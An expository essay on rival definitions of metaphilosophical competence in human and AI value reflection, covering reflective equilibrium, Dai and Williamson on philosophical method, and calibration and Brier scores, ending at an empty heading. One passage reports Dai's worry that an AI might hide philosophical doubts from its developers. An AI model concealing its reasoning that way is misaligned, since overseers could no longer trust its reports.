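# Rival definitions of metaphilosophical competence for human and AI reflectors

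## Value reflection and why skill at philosophy is said to matter for it

Metaphilosophical competence is the ability to reason well about how to answer philosophical questions. It differs from having good answers, because a person can hold sensible views on free will or the treatment of animals through luck or upbringing and still not know how to proceed when a new question arises or two respectable arguments conflict. The term is used mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, where some writers hold that a person or an AI system that keeps revising its values without this ability will end up with arbitrary ones, though they disagree about what the ability is.

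They worry about value reflection, the process of revising one's values through argument, new information and comparison of cases. Most people do some of it. For example, someone who has eaten pork since childhood reads about how farms keep pigs, realizes she would be outraged to see a dog in the same conditions, and either changes what she eats or tries to work out what is different about dogs. A "reflector" can be a person, a group that revises its values through public debate or, in principle, an AI system.

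An AI usually has occasion to reflect on its values when it meets an unfamiliar case. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, compares people's existing intuitions to a model's training data. In his view, those intuitions cover a limited range of cases, and people use philosophy to apply concepts such as honesty or harm outside that range. He expects that AI systems will have to extend such concepts much further, because they will face decisions very unlike the ones humans are used to making.

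Several proposals would have powerful AI serve the values people would hold after reflection rather than their current ones. Present preferences are a doubtful target, partly because, as Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, sociopaths and sadists have preferences too. Ordinary preferences can also look bad in hindsight. In the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), by Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who has written on these questions since 2010, a reader argued that past civilizations, given the chance to make their values permanent, would probably have included the obedience of wives to husbands. Most people also have no considered view on much of what a powerful AI might decide, such as how to settle space.

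The proposals differ over who does the reflecting. The AI might estimate what people would want on reflection and act on the estimate. Alternatively, simulated people might reflect inside a protected virtual environment while the AI takes its goals from them, an idea that Dai mentions in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). In the philosopher Toby Ord's "Long Reflection", humanity itself reflects, which Ord thinks should ideally take thousands of years, and meanwhile puts off the most dangerous technologies and choices. In all three proposals, if the reflection reaches arbitrary conclusions, everything that depends on them will be arbitrary too. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, in an interview with the research organization Forethought, leaned toward telling AI to do what is objectively good instead. But he expected this to lead eventually to the same result as telling it to do what people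 would want on reflection, which assumes that reflection would lead people to want what is objectively good.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophy has a standard account of value reflection, which comes mainly from John Rawls. A reflector adjusts its general principles and its judgments about cases in light of each other until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

Suppose the pork eater accepts the principle that a pleasant taste does not justify seriously harming a creature that can suffer. She also judges that there is nothing wrong with eating pigs. Once she learns that the pigs she eats suffered badly, she cannot keep both. She can drop the judgment and stop eating pork, or she can keep it and amend the principle to protect only, for example, creatures able to plan for the future. But newborn babies cannot plan for the future either, and she is unlikely to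 think that anyone may harm them for a pleasant taste. So she amends the principle again or reconsiders her judgment about pork.

The method does not settle which of the two she should give up. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, allows for revising the principles, the judgments or both. Most moral philosophers favor a demanding version, "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories, here including theories about animal minds. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he also conceded that even one person may be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and that the course the reflection happens to take may affect where it ends.

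### Three things "convergence" can mean

That concession causes the trouble, because people who rely on reflection usually hope that it converges. Convergence can mean three things here. *Stability* means that one reflector's views stop changing. *Agreement* means that reflectors with different starting points reach the same views. *Endorsed convergence* is agreement on views that the reflectors would still accept if they knew how they had reached them.

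People can easily reach stable views without agreeing, as when one gives up meat for good and another settles permanently on a principle that doesn't cover animals. They can just as easily agree without their views being stable. A group of friends with different diets might all become vegetarian after seeing the same documentary, then all lapse the following year.

Agreement and stability together don't guarantee endorsement. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagined asking someone for the prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long, then hypnotizing that person into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. A hundred people hypnotized this way would agree, and would keep agreeing, but any of them who learned of the hypnosis would presumably drop the belief. Endorsed convergence requires agreement by definition, so one person can't have it alone, but it doesn't require stability.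 Two people may agree, approve of every step that led them to agree, and both change their minds next year when someone produces a better argument.

Reflection can produce values that are coherent but wrong. A standard objection to reflective equilibrium concerns someone who starts from the judgment that killing at random is morally required and builds a coherent outlook around it. A whole community could do the same and be satisfied with how it reached its views.

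People dispute whether there is anything further to be right about, and the factorization example comes from an argument over this question. A commenter who does not believe in objective moral truth had suggested that a person's true values are simply the ones she reaches through a process she endorses. The example was meant as a counterexample, since someone could search sincerely for a hundred years on the best available computer and still miss a factor. One reply was that a number has the same factors whatever method anyone uses to look for them, while on this view of ethics the output of the process *is* the goal, so there is nothing else to miss. That reply seems fair, but its author also admitted to not knowing which process to endorse, and saw choosing one as partly a matter of discovery. Someone who rejects moral truth can therefore still choose a bad way to reflect.

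### The claim about competence

The claim that reflection converges only if the reflector is competent at metaphilosophy is worth examining when "convergence" means endorsed convergence. If it means stability, the claim is plainly false, because a dogmatist who refuses to listen to objections has stable views. The claim also fails if convergence means agreement, since propaganda can bring people with very different starting points to the same view.

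One argument that philosophical skill matters for value reflection is that what a reflector learns first affects how it interprets everything it learns later. Another comment on Dai's 2026 post gives the example of a reflector who plans to "learn a bunch of facts" and must choose whether to start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Slightly different versions of the same process may end in violent disagreement. On this view, a competent reflector would notice such influences and correct for them, while an incompetent one would credit good arguments for conclusions that were due to what it happened to read first.

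Endorsed convergence depends on what reflectors would accept if they knew their own history, and an incompetent reflector may be a poor judge of that as well. A cult member who learns exactly how the cult recruited him may approve of every step. If incompetent acceptance counts as endorsement, endorsement is too easy to obtain, but if endorsement is defined to require competence, the claim becomes true by definition. Any account of competence has to avoid both problems.

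The claim is also only that competence is necessary, so competent reflectors might still reach different conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts that two people could reach conflicting equilibria with equal justification, and he regards this as pluralism rather than a threat to objectivity.

### Where the claim came from

Dai set out the original worry in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI. Dai argued that to build a safe and benevolent AI, humans would have to solve either metaphilosophy or most of the outstanding problems of philosophy, and would have only decades to do it. Solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding what philosophy is, how people do it and how to program a machine to do it. Dai was not optimistic, but thought solving metaphilosophy would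 be slightly easier.

Dai used an imaginary agent to explain why a sufficiently intelligent machine may not pick up philosophy on its own. Before seeing any evidence, the agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express. These probabilities are its prior. It revises them by the standard rule as it gets evidence, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent could be very good at getting what it wants, but it could never discover that its prior was wrong, because it can only shift probability among hypotheses the prior already contains. Humans can apparently step back and question the prior, and Dai could not say why. Perhaps nearly all minds can do philosophy and the imaginary agent is an exception. Perhaps evolution produced the ability as a by-product of something else, or humans just got lucky. A developer can count on an AI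 gaining the ability without deliberate effort only if nearly all minds have it.

In 2018 another LessWrong writer, zhukeepa, used the phrase "metaphilosophical competence" for what a person would need to become enormously more powerful without disaster. Dai's 2019 post described philosophy as a process that may reach the right answer without ever signaling that it has finished. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else worked on the problem and described the positions of four unnamed acquaintances. One expected an early aligned AI to make digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophy to them. Another had an unpublished solution but no time to write it up. The other two took the problem seriously but spent most of their time on other things. A skeptical commenter suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are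 no correct preferences, and that people who reason abstractly for long without contact with reality tend to get lost. Dai had also considered the first possibility and wished that more people would study it.

The disagreement had sharpened by 2026. Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced AI will be *able* to do philosophy well more or less by default, and worries mainly about whether it will be disposed to do so in ways humans would endorse. Dai replied that AI might overtake humans in most fields while its philosophy lagged or was distorted, and that by then it would probably be too late to stop. In July Dai went further, arguing that more time to think would not be enough even for humans, because they are bad at philosophy and do not realize how bad.

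Ord answered that he and Dai were describing parts of the same project. He said humanity has made dramatic moral progress over three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances, and he expects it to succeed if it has long enough and can avoid the traps along the way. Dai thinks people's flaws may lead them into a trap, or make them overconfident so that they stop early. Forethought's interview with Dai raised the more radical question of whether a good future needs philosophical convergence at all, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

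### What to ask of a definition

Ord also admitted to being unsure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. Anyone who defines metaphilosophical competence should be able to give that statement a meaning, and three questions help to show whether a definition does so.

A useful definition of skill at philosophy identifies something that the pork eater does, or fails to do, at an identifiable point while she revises her principle. The phrase "being good at philosophy" doesn't identify a specific skill.

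It is unclear whether anyone can test for skill at philosophy without already knowing the right philosophical answers. Forecasters eventually learn whether their forecasts came true, but in ethics, as Carlsmith notes, no such feedback arrives, and philosophers may be wrong even where they agree. A test that requires known answers therefore cannot be used on the questions for which people most want a test.

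A measure of philosophical competence that works on a candid human could badly mislead when applied to an AI, because developers can shape an AI's opinions in ways that no teacher can shape a student's. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai worries that an AI whose training rewards confidence in serving humans may suppress any philosophical doubt on the subject, or keep the doubt and hide it.

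Six definitions are in use. A reflector might satisfy several of them, and people dispute which, if any, would make its reflection converge.

- Competence is choosing good methods for questions that have no established method.
- Competence is calibrated uncertainty, so that of the philosophical claims a reflector holds with 80% confidence, about 80% are true.
- Competence is knowing when to suspend judgment, which means deliberately leaving a considered question open and is different from giving each answer a probability of 50%.
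- Competence is catching one's own conceptual errors, such as letting the word "harm" change its meaning halfway through an argument.
- Competence is whatever produces good results, whether that means handling vast power without catastrophe or answering correctly the questions that someone can check.
- Competence is doing philosophy in the way that humans would endorse on reflection.

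## Competence as choosing good methods

On one definition, metaphilosophical competence is skill in choosing methods. A competent reflector understands what philosophy does and picks a suitable method for each question. The pork eater faces this choice when her principle about suffering conflicts with her judgment about pigs. She can revise one of the two, learn more about pigs, or first clarify what she means by "harm". Her skill depends on which she chooses and whether she has a good reason to think it suits the question.

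Choosing philosophical methods well requires some idea of what they are for. Dai tried to supply one in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which offers several overlapping descriptions of philosophy rather than a single definition.

### What philosophy does, on Dai's account

Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions that confuse them or that they have no established method for answering. Finding out whether 8,191 is prime does not require philosophy, because anyone can follow a known procedure, but there is no such procedure for deciding whether the interests of insects count morally.

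People tend to lack a method for cases unlike any they have dealt with before. Machine-learning researchers call this situation distributional shift, meaning that a system receives inputs outside the range it was trained on. One of Dai's examples is the choice between torturing one person and putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of an astronomically large number of people. A trained system will usually extrapolate to a strange case in what Dai considers an essentially random way, whereas a person can sometimes notice that the case is strange, feel confused, and stop to reason about it.

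A commenter thought the confusion was not very mysterious. If a coin lands heads a thousand times and then tails, a good statistical learner becomes less sure what to expect and starts exploring. This may well explain how people notice a strange case. It explains less well what they do next when, as with the dust specks, they cannot run another trial.

Dai sees no obvious limit to the problems people can tackle with philosophical reasoning, and suggests that it may be a fully general way of solving problems. But it is so slow that people can spend their whole lives on one question without becoming very confident in an answer. Dai concludes that people should use it to find faster methods, and thinks this is what happened historically. Philosophers worked on how science should settle questions about nature, instead of settling them one at a time. They also developed logic for questions about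 proof and decision theory for questions about choice. Metaphilosophy would provide a method for philosophical problems themselves.

Dai's last comparison is with the "General Turing Machine" described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem by writing down an answer and halting. A General Turing Machine can edit what it has written. It counts as having solved the problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the final version is correct, even if it never halts.

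Suppose such a machine has to determine whether a given program will ever finish running, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. The machine writes "no" and starts running the program. If the program finishes, the machine changes "no" to "yes". It ends up right about every program after at most one edit, but someone who sees "no" can't tell whether it will later change to "yes".

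Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this. In mathematics a proof normally ends an argument, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and repairing gaps. In philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. Another commenter mentioned the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which by the commenter's count stood for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier found counterexamples. In a simple case of this type, a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She believes it is noon, has a good reason to, and is right, but hardly anyone would say that she *knows* it is noon. A philosopher in 1900 could not have told from the definition's long survival that someone would find counterexamples.

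### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

A developer might find it hard to copy this process by training an AI on what philosophers have said and written. To show why, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating a hidden state in response to past arguments. The hidden state affects how the reasoner later proposes and evaluates ideas and arguments.

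The pork eater does all three. She thinks of the objection about newborn babies and judges it serious. After making this mistake once, she becomes quicker to check what a principle implies about babies and warier of principles that happen to suit her appetite. That last change might not show up in anything she says or writes at the time.

Evaluation looks like the easiest part for machine learning to capture, because a developer can collect people's verdicts on arguments and train a model to predict them. Dai thought there was too little data from which to learn how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. One shortcut is to train only the evaluator and then search for the arguments it scores most highly. Dai allowed that this might work, but saw no reason to be confident that leaving out the rest would be harmless, especially in the long run. The search might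 find arguments that exploit quirks of the evaluator. The evaluator's standards would also stop developing when its training ended. For example, a model trained on philosophers' verdicts from 1950 would presumably still score the old definition of knowledge highly.

Proposing arguments looks like less of an obstacle than it did when Dai wrote in early 2019, because language models now produce philosophical arguments on request in any quantity. The hidden state is still a difficulty, because published papers record what philosophers concluded but very little about how years of argument changed the way they think.

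A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning kept out of their training. People could go ahead with a proposed action once the models reliably agreed it was acceptable. Dai answered that all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would think to test for, because nobody had yet realized they existed. Dai wanted to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand what doing mathematics or science involves.

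### Williamson's view that philosophy is nothing special

The Oxford logician Timothy Williamson argued in *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a February 2026 lecture in London, that philosophy is much less unusual than philosophers like to think. "Science" can mean natural science, with its experiments and measuring instruments, or more broadly any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. Mathematics is a science only in the broader sense, and Williamson would say the same of history. He recalled telling a hard-line admirer of natural science that a historian, not a physicist, is the person to ask about what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg. The man replied that history was not really a source of knowledge, but he had no good answer about mathematics.

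Williamson puts philosophy alongside mathematics and history, and he called the belief that it is unlike every other discipline a "narcissistic delusion". In his view, philosophers' evidence is everything they know, including logical proofs, common sense, the findings of other fields and judgments about hypothetical cases, which physicists also use. He thinks philosophy could become more scientific, for example by building simplified models, as biologists do, where philosophers have tended to look for laws without exceptions.

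*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, argues that if Williamson is right, choosing philosophical methods well is largely a matter of ordinary scientific judgment, and AI developers may not need a special theory of philosophy. On his view, philosophers' methods overlap heavily with those of the sciences, so an AI that can carry out scientific methods should be able to carry out philosophical ones as well. Williamson also holds that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through visionary leaps. If so, many copies of an AI could divide the work. The post nevertheless tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

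Dai replied to the post that people have formal models of science and mathematics but nothing remotely like them for philosophy. The formal model of science is Solomonoff induction, which learns from evidence much as the imaginary agent in Dai's 2010 argument does. It gives each program *n* bits long a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ and discards programs whose output conflicts with the observations. The probability that the next observation will be a 1 is then roughly the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output a 1 next. No computer can carry this out in full, but it gives an exact ideal to approximate. The formal model of mathematics is logic and set theory, which specify what counts as a proof.

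Dai admits that these models are "very far from perfect". But if philosophy is just another science, Dai asks, why do people understand its nature so much less well, and why have formalization, human progress and AI training all gone so much better in mathematics and natural science?

Williamson's writings contain material for a partial answer. Working scientists do not get their methods from a formal model either. In his view, they learn to recognize an overcomplicated theory partly through experience in their own field. Historians have no formal model of history, and few people think they need one to make progress. Dai could reply that Solomonoff induction already covers history in principle, because historians make claims about events that left traces. The question of whether insects count morally is different, because no trace will show the answer.

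That seems right about ethics. It is less convincing about the philosophy of language, where, as Williamson points out, philosophers and linguists often work on the same questions with similar methods. Williamson may be right about much of philosophy but wrong about ethics, on which value reflection mostly depends.

### Wisdom as managing one's strategies

Psychologists have arrived at a similar definition of competence without a theory of philosophy. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) treat wisdom as the ability to deal with "intractable" problems. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake cannot be put on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the situation is far outside anyone's experience. Such problems closely resemble the questions Dai describes, which have no established method.

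On their account, people approach such problems with *object-level strategies*, such as rules of thumb, stories about what caused what, and formal procedures. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost", though each is good advice at times. A wise person therefore also needs *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and manage her own thinking. She uses it to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result isn't absurd.

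An example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who realizes that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, considers whether anything unusual about the case makes the colleague's expertise less relevant, and then defers to him.

On this account, an AI could also appear competent without being so. Developers usually train a model by scoring its outputs, and Johnson and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could imitate a wise person's decisions without choosing strategies as a wise person does. As one remedy, they suggest having the model report both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. To test for wisdom, they would give models new and detailed dilemmas and have raters score the models' reasoning against criteria fixed in advance.

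Both ideas assume that somebody can recognize the right strategy. In cardiology, patients' later health provides some check on the raters' judgments. In ethics, raters rely mostly on their own opinions. Developers could favor methods with a good record on checkable questions, but few ethical questions are checkable.

Thane Ruthenis's prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* offers a criterion that doesn't depend on raters. It defines wisdom as a set of higher-level rules of thumb for predicting what would happen in the world if an agent used particular ordinary rules of thumb. So the pork eater might ask what would happen to someone who amended her principles whenever they were inconvenient. The question is sensible, but to decide whether the predicted consequences are *good*, she has to rely on the values she is trying to revise.

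### A repugnant implication under two methods

The choice of method matters most when an attractive theory implies something that seems terrible. For example, utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, so it appears to imply that you should push an innocent person in front of a runaway trolley if this is the only way to save five others. Suppose a reflector finds utilitarianism persuasive but judges that pushing the person would be wrong.

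In a blog post called *Biting Bullets*, the philosopher Daniel Greco describes two temperaments that philosophers bring to such conflicts. "Particularists" give more weight to judgments about cases. "Bullet biters" look for a simple general theory and accept its conclusions even when they are strange. Greco sees these as the ends of a spectrum.

A reflector who trusts cases treats her judgment much as a scientist treats an observation. The theory implies that pushing is right, but she can see that it is wrong, so she concludes that the theory is false. She might replace it with "produce the most happiness, except by using force on someone who threatens nobody". Then she considers a shove that would break a stranger's wrist but save a thousand lives. This seems fine to her, so she adds a clause about minor injuries. Next she imagines a person on the bridge who begs her to push, and she adds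 a clause about consent. Her theory now fits every judgment she has considered.

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of a book on philosophical method, argues that this kind of success should worry her. After Gettier, philosophers spent decades producing longer definitions of knowledge and more elaborate counterexamples without converging on anything. Williamson compares this to overfitting in science. Given *n* measurements, a scientist can generally find a polynomial with *n* adjustable coefficients whose curve passes through every point. If one measurement is wrong, the curve passes through that point too, so the error goes unnoticed. The curve usually misses new measurements, and a more complicated equation that fits them may swing even more wildly between the points. A simpler curve would miss many points slightly, but the bad measurement would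 stand out.

The danger is considerable even if people's judgments about cases are very reliable. Suppose a branch of philosophy relies on sixty such judgments, each with an independent 97% chance of being correct. The chance that all sixty are correct is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%, so a theory that fits all of them probably fits at least one mistake.

A reflector who trusts simple principles would keep utilitarianism and try to explain why pushing only seems wrong. Williamson (2023) argues in another draft chapter, *Heuristics*, that people judge many cases by quick rules that usually work but sometimes fail, and that these rules produce "fool's counterexamples" to true theories. The utilitarian Peter Singer (2005) used the same idea in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* to answer the objection that utilitarianism conflicts with common moral intuitions.

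The website article *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses* suggests a way to make such a judgment look suspect. In its version of the case, all six people are inside suitcases that someone has shuffled, so none of them knows who is on the bridge and who is on the track. Pushing raises each person's chance of living from one in six to five in six, so all six would have reason to want the push. The article concludes that resistance to pushing in the ordinary case looks like special pleading for whoever is lucky enough to be on the bridge.

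Williamson thinks that anyone who dismisses an unwelcome judgment as the product of an unreliable rule needs to support that explanation. For example, someone who wants to defend the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief by explaining away Gettier's cases would have to identify the rule that misleads people, give independent evidence that they use it, and show how it produces the judgment. The defender would also have to explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief, and not to something that fits people's use of the word better. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

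The utilitarian can perhaps meet the first three demands in the trolley case. She can propose that people follow a rule against using force on the innocent, point to their behavior in ordinary life, and show that the rule condemns the push. The last demand is harder, because she needs to explain why "wrong" means something like "produces less happiness than an alternative" when competent speakers often refuse to use the word that way. Otherwise, the rule against force might be part of morality that utilitarianism leaves out.

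Williamson advises giving "somewhat more weight" to simplicity and strength than philosophers have, while still caring about fit with the data. A reflector who follows this advice knows which way to adjust but not how far. The comparison with science is also weaker in ethics. Scientists discover overfitting when their predictions fail, but the reflector can only test her theory against her judgments about more cases, and the same faulty rule may be behind those judgments too.

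Other philosophers question both methods. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks what entitles philosophers to rely on simplicity. Klampfer (2018), in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, calls the record of thought experiments in contemporary moral philosophy disappointing. A competent reflector can still choose between the methods on better grounds than preference. She has some reason to keep her judgment about pushing if she cannot explain it in a way that meets Williamson's demands, and some reason to suspect her judgments about cases if her theory needs a new clause for almost every case.

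Williamson thinks that an AI trained on an enormous set of human answers to thought experiments might come to answer new ones much as people do, but that this would not reveal which human answers are false. Such an AI would resemble the evaluator in Dai's model and rely on verdicts about cases as completely as just about any reflector could. Williamson and Dai disagree about how special philosophy is, but both give reasons to doubt that training an AI to reproduce human verdicts would make it good at philosophy.

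### By what method does one choose a method?

The obvious objection to defining competence as choosing good methods is that the choice requires a method. Suppose the two reflectors argue about how to handle the trolley case. The one who trusts cases concludes that her opponent's method is bad because it implies that it is right to push innocent people off bridges. Her opponent replies that her theory needs more and more exceptions, which he takes as evidence that her method is the bad one. Each has relied on a method to defend that same method. If they appeal to a further method, they will need a reason to trust that one too.

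Commenters on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* raised a practical version of the objection. One observed that nobody would expect much from someone who couldn't understand mathematics and planned to work on metamathematics instead. Another pointed out that walking is easier than programming a robot to walk. This commenter expected that philosophers would first have to solve many ordinary philosophical problems, and might then discover general methods in what the solutions had in common.

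Dai replied that people already know how to do the equivalent of walking, because they do philosophy, though very slowly, so metaphilosophers have a working example to study. Dai added that a general problem can be easier than a particular one. For example, a programmer who barely understands a complicated decision problem may enable an AI to solve it by giving the AI a good theory of decision-making. This shows that working on methods first could succeed, though it gives little idea of how likely that is.

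A more basic reply is that no inquiry starts from a method that somebody chose. People could see long before they had any theory of vision, and they relied on their eyes while they worked out how eyes mislead them. In *Heuristics*, Williamson points out that scientists still depend on their senses, which use many fallible shortcuts. Scientists introduced checks for particular errors as they found them, and he thinks philosophers may be able to do the same. He grants that people may correct one rule of thumb by relying on another, or even on a further use of the same one. Johnson and colleagues suspect that human metacognition is mainly a product of evolution. If so, a person who keeps asking how she chose her way of choosing will eventually reach abilities she never chose.

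I think this shows that a reflector doesn't need a first method, but how far she can get by correcting herself depends on where she starts and what checks she has. Someone fooled by a stick that looks bent in water can take it out and look again, but ethics offers few checks as independent as that. Evolution presumably favored habits of thought that worked well enough in ordinary life, which didn't include deciding what to do about insects or the settlement of space. Two reflectors who start with different habits could each correct many mistakes and still disagree about the trolley case. An AI's starting habits come largely from its training, so its developers have to choose some of them, using whatever methods they already have.

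## Competence as calibrated uncertainty about philosophical claims

If competence is calibrated uncertainty, a reflector may use any method, even one she cannot show to be the best, provided that her confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose the pork eater is now 80% confident that it is wrong to eat pigs raised as hers were. Nobody could tell from that claim alone whether she is calibrated, because calibration depends on her record over many claims.

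*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists measure calibration. They might ask a bridge player before each hand how likely she is to win it. They sort her forecasts into ten ranges, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and compare each range with how often she won the hands in it.

### Scoring a set of beliefs

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability she gives each claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. If she gives a claim 80%, her squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. If she really thinks the probability is 80%, she has no reason to exaggerate, because her expected squared difference is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2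 × 0.64 = 0.16, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.20.

Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability*, despite its name, measures error. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that are true, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated person. *Resolution* measures how well she separates true claims from false ones. It is the average squared gap between the share of true claims at each stated probability and the share overall, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* depends only on the share *p* of all the claims that are true. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them are true.

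Two reflectors, B and C, answer ten yes/no questions by giving the probability that the answer is yes:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

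Four of the five questions that B gives 80% have the answer yes, as does one of the five that B gives 20%. The same is true of C, so both are perfectly calibrated. The shares of yes answers, 0.8 and 0.2, are each 0.3 away from 0.5, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and both reflectors score 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Someone who answers 50% throughout is also perfectly calibrated, but has no resolution and scores 0.25. If B had said 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, B's resolution would be the same, but reliability would rise to 0.04 and the score to 0.20.

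B and C nevertheless take opposite sides on questions 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each is right about two of them. If these questions were about which animals count morally, B and C might treat pigs and fish in opposite ways, and neither could criticize the other's calibration or accuracy.

If B and C both adopted the average of their two probabilities, they would agree on every question and improve their scores to 0.124. But they would no longer be calibrated, because they would give a probability of only 80% to yes on questions 1, 2 and 3, where the answer is always yes, and 20% on questions 8, 9 and 10, where it is always no. If competence were calibration alone, averaging would make B and C less competent even though it would make them more accurate and bring them into agreement.

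### Calibration without knowledge

The person who always answers 50% shows that calibration can take very little knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a similar example from weather forecasting, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide when to hang out the washing.

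*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature and proves that a forecaster who sometimes chooses at random can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies in the long run, whatever Nature does. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can do badly, because Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives less than a 50% chance of rain and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

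One way to do this is for the forecaster to use only the forecasts 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and to record how often it rained after each. If one of them matches its record so far, she uses it. Otherwise she can always find two neighbors, say 35% and 45%, such that it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too seldom after the higher one. She picks between them at random. Rain would improve the record of the higher forecast and worsen that of the lower, and a dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds, the two effects roughly cancel on average, so her calibration errors become negligible as the days go by. The method requires only a record of past forecasts and rain, so she can use it without knowing any meteorology.

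A philosopher could not use this procedure, because nobody tells her the correct answers to questions such as whether insects count morally. But she could more easily make herself perfectly calibrated by pairing every philosophical claim with its negation and giving each a probability of 50%. Assuming that every claim is either true or false, exactly half of the claims on her list will be true, even if she has not thought about any of them.

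Foster and Hart conclude that people should judge experts by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. In their view, expertise lies in sorting cases. A forecaster who has noticed that rain in her town usually lasts exactly two days can separate the days when it will probably continue from those when it will probably stop, which gives her better resolution than someone who has not noticed.

Calibration is still worth having when people act on their beliefs. In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart show that someone who always takes the best action according to calibrated forecasts could not have done better by consistently treating one of her forecasts as a different number. Suppose the pork eater acts on many claims about animals that she holds at 95%, but only 70% of them are true. She would have made better decisions by treating 95% as 70%.

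A better version of the definition is that a competent reflector has a low Brier score on philosophical questions. This makes competence harder to test. Someone who assigns 50% to every claim and its negation is calibrated whichever claims are true, but nobody can measure a philosopher's resolution without knowing which of her claims are true.

### Nearby facts and impossible disagreements

The pork eater can at least check her confidence on related questions with known answers. She could estimate how many pigs her country slaughters in a year, or judge whether pigs can learn to find food with a mirror, and then look up the answers. If only 60% of the claims she was 80% confident in turned out to be true, she would have some reason to lower her confidence about ethics as well.

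This assumes that habits of confidence carry over from facts to philosophy. They may not, because people presumably become calibrated about facts by finding out when they were wrong, which seldom happens in ethics. Calibration can also be fragile in AI systems. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, note that training a language model to be a capable assistant tends to make it more accurate but overconfident, and less well calibrated than the model it started from. Developers often lack even calibration figures on factual questions for comparison. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) complains that they still do not routinely report calibration for their models.

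Kong and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes detect miscalibration without knowing the correct answers. In their example, one forecaster gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling half the time and a 70% chance the other half. If that forecaster is calibrated, the investment doubles 40% of the time. Another forecaster always says 50%, so at least one of them is miscalibrated, however often the investment actually doubles.

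A similar limit applies to B and C. A calibrated person who only ever says 80% or 20% is on the wrong side of one question in five. Whenever two such people take opposite sides on a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 40% of the questions, which is how often B and C disagree. If two moral philosophers with this level of confidence disagreed on 60%, at least one of them would be miscalibrated. An observer who knew none of the right answers could detect this, but could not tell which philosopher was miscalibrated. Kong and colleagues correct one model by assuming that another is calibrated, but moral philosophers have not agreed on anyone whose calibration they could assume.

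### Predicting what colleagues think

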